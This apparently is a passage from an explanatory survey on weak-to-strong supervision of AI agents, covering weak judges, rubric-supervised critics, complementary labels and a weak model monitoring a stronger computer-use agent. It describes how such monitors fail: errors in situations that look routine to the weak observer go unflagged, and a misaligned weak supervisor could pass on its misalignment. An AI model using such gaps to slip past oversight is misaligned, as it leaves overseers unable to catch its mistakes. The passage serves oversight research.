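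Attempts by a different agent may be useful. When the expert-trained strong model tried each WebShop test task eight times, keeping its best attempt by environment score raised its average only from 51.0 to 52.3, so its attempts must have been very similar or about equally good. An agent that fails in different ways could supply situations and mistakes that the strong model rarely produces. In one published example, the task is to find a nutmeg-coloured concealer for sensitive skin. The expert-trained model repeats wrong actions until it fails with a score of 0. The DPO student scores 0.5 by buying a product that only partly fits, and the tree-search student searches in more detail and chooses more precisely.

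Learning from a weak agent's attempts extends the text experiments, because the student's own choices can lead it to situations the weak agent never reached. The student still scores higher, which shows that recorded trajectories from a weaker agent can improve a stronger one. The result doesn't show what happens when the weaker agent must also choose which trajectories to imitate.

### Letting the weak model judge

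A control experiment on the same attempts and environments could test whether the weak agent's evaluations are enough to train the strong model. The weak agent would score each finished trajectory without seeing the environment's score. The researchers would then build three trees, one with the weak agent's scores, one with the environment's scores and one with the environment's scores shuffled at random. They would train a copy of the strong model on each tree, from the same starting weights, and test all three copies with the true environment score. If the model trained on the weak agent's scores performed nearly as well as the one trained on the environment's scores, weak evaluation would be enough. If it did no better than the one trained on shuffled scores, the useful signal would have come from the environment.

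In the shopping example, suppose the weak judge ignores the material and the size, and scores short attempts slightly higher. It gives attempt A 0.8, attempts B and C 0.9 each, and attempt D 0.3. The polyester shirt now has a score of 0.9 and the cotton shirt an average of 0.85, so following the highest averages leads to attempt C, whose true score is 0.2. The search works as well as before, but the scores it follows are wrong. If the judge ignores material in every task, a capable student can learn to ignore it too.

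Ye and colleagues acknowledge part of this risk. They warn that a student might imitate errors that are easy to learn, and that a deliberately misaligned weak model could pass on its misalignment. They did not test either case.

How unreliable such a judge would be depends on the task. In one benchmark, *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), agents wrote code to convert neuroscience data into a reusable form, and other agents rated their decisions with the rubric that human evaluators used. Without a reference solution, the agent judges' ratings had a correlation of only about 0.25 with a human's, compared with 0.607 between two humans.

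The judges also agreed more with each other than with the humans, at 0.726 for the judge that had the reference solution. The researchers infer that agents rate by their own criterion. A consistent criterion is worse for a student than random disagreement, because the student can learn it. These judges were not chosen to be weaker than the agents they rated, so a weak judge might do even worse.

### Agents without a perfect score

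Outside simulations, there is often no score that settles whether an attempt succeeded. Benchmarks for coding agents can run unit tests, but ordinary use gives only occasional and noisy signs of success, as *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) points out. The study trains a critic, a model that scores an agent's work, on rubrics that describe the agent's behaviour in each segment of a session and on real outcomes, such as whether the code survived in the project. Code survival was a more precise signal than whether someone merged the agent's changes, because it is easier to trace to a particular piece of work.

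The critic's scores helped select training data and choose among several attempts. Stopping unpromising attempts early saved 83% of the computation. This is closer to the conditions under which developers would supervise agents, but it isn't a weak-to-strong experiment in the 2023 sense, because the evidence comes from noisy outcomes rather than a less capable supervisor. The paper recommends using critics as one signal among many.

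Weak human judgement appears in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025). It uses complementary labels, which state only that a certain answer is wrong. An expert may be able to rule out one option without knowing the right one. If the label picks at random among the wrong options of a question with K choices, an agent's accuracy follows from the share q of questions on which it avoids the excluded option:

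$$\text{accuracy} = 1-(K-1)(1-q)$$

With four options and q = 0.90, the estimated accuracy is 0.70. The study had two automatic methods use this kind of feedback to search for good agent workflows, which are arrangements of prompts and model calls. On three sets of questions, including hard science and medical texts, both methods found workflows that beat manually designed ones. The agents answered questions and did not act in an environment. The feedback contained little information but was not systematically wrong, so the result is better evidence about sparse supervision than about supervisors with blind spots.

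A weak model can also guide a search directly. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) uses a weak model's signals to decide which continuations to explore as a strong model writes, and raises Llama 3 8B's summarization score from 1.89 to 2.19. The weak evaluator takes the place of the environment score, but the strong model isn't trained. The branches are also pieces of text, and the evaluator doesn't have to predict their consequences.

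### A weak observer for computer-use agents

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) has a weak model monitor a stronger one. The agents operate a computer through its graphical interface on tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. Because running a frontier model at every step is expensive, a small open model starts each task and hands over to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 when the small model seems likely to fail. The method trains neither model.

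The signal for handing over comes from the weak model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes while choosing an action. The researchers first record these vectors on a separate set of tasks and label them as belonging to successes or failures. For a new vector h, the uncertainty score is

$$u(h) = d^2_{\text{success}}(h) - d^2_{\text{failure}}(h)$$

where each d is a distance to the average of the recorded successes or failures, adjusted for how much the vectors normally vary. If the squared distance is 9 to the successes and 5 to the failures, the score is 4, and the situation resembles past failures more than past successes. Above a set threshold, the strong agent takes over and keeps control until the end.

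From then on, the weak model acts as an observer. After every third step, it works out what it would do next, and the method computes an uncertainty score from the weak model's hidden state. If the score is in the top tenth of recorded scores, the system discards the strong agent's planned action and asks the agent to reconsider with more reasoning effort. The system can do this at most six times per task.

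With four weak agents, the system recovered 75% to 102% of the gap between the weak agent alone and Opus 5 alone, at 69% to 81% of the cost of always using Opus 5. The best-documented case is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which reached 73.7% success in combination with Opus 5, compared with 72.9% for Opus 5 alone. The recovery percentages use the PGR formula, but they don't measure generalization. Sending a random share p of the tasks to the strong agent gives an average success rate of (1 − p) times the weak agent's rate plus p times the strong agent's, which recovers a share p of the gap without any generalization. In the experiments, random escalation recovered 37% to 69% of the gap. The method's contribution is its improvement over random escalation, which was 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points of task success.

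The weak model's judgement also depends partly on a strong model. A Manager, which runs on the strong model, divides each task into subgoals and assesses whether the agent has reached them. These assessments, together with the final results of the tasks, determine which recorded hidden states count as successes. Wang and colleagues thus use a weak model to detect problems based on examples labelled by more reliable sources.

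The observer only prompts Opus 5 to reconsider and never suggests an action, much as the critic in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* gives feedback without a final judgement. The approach assumes that situations that are hard for the weak model are, on average, also hard for the strong one. That may hold for a confusing menu or a loop of failed clicks. But if the strong agent makes a mistake in a situation that looks routine to the weak model, the uncertainty score stays low and the action goes ahead.
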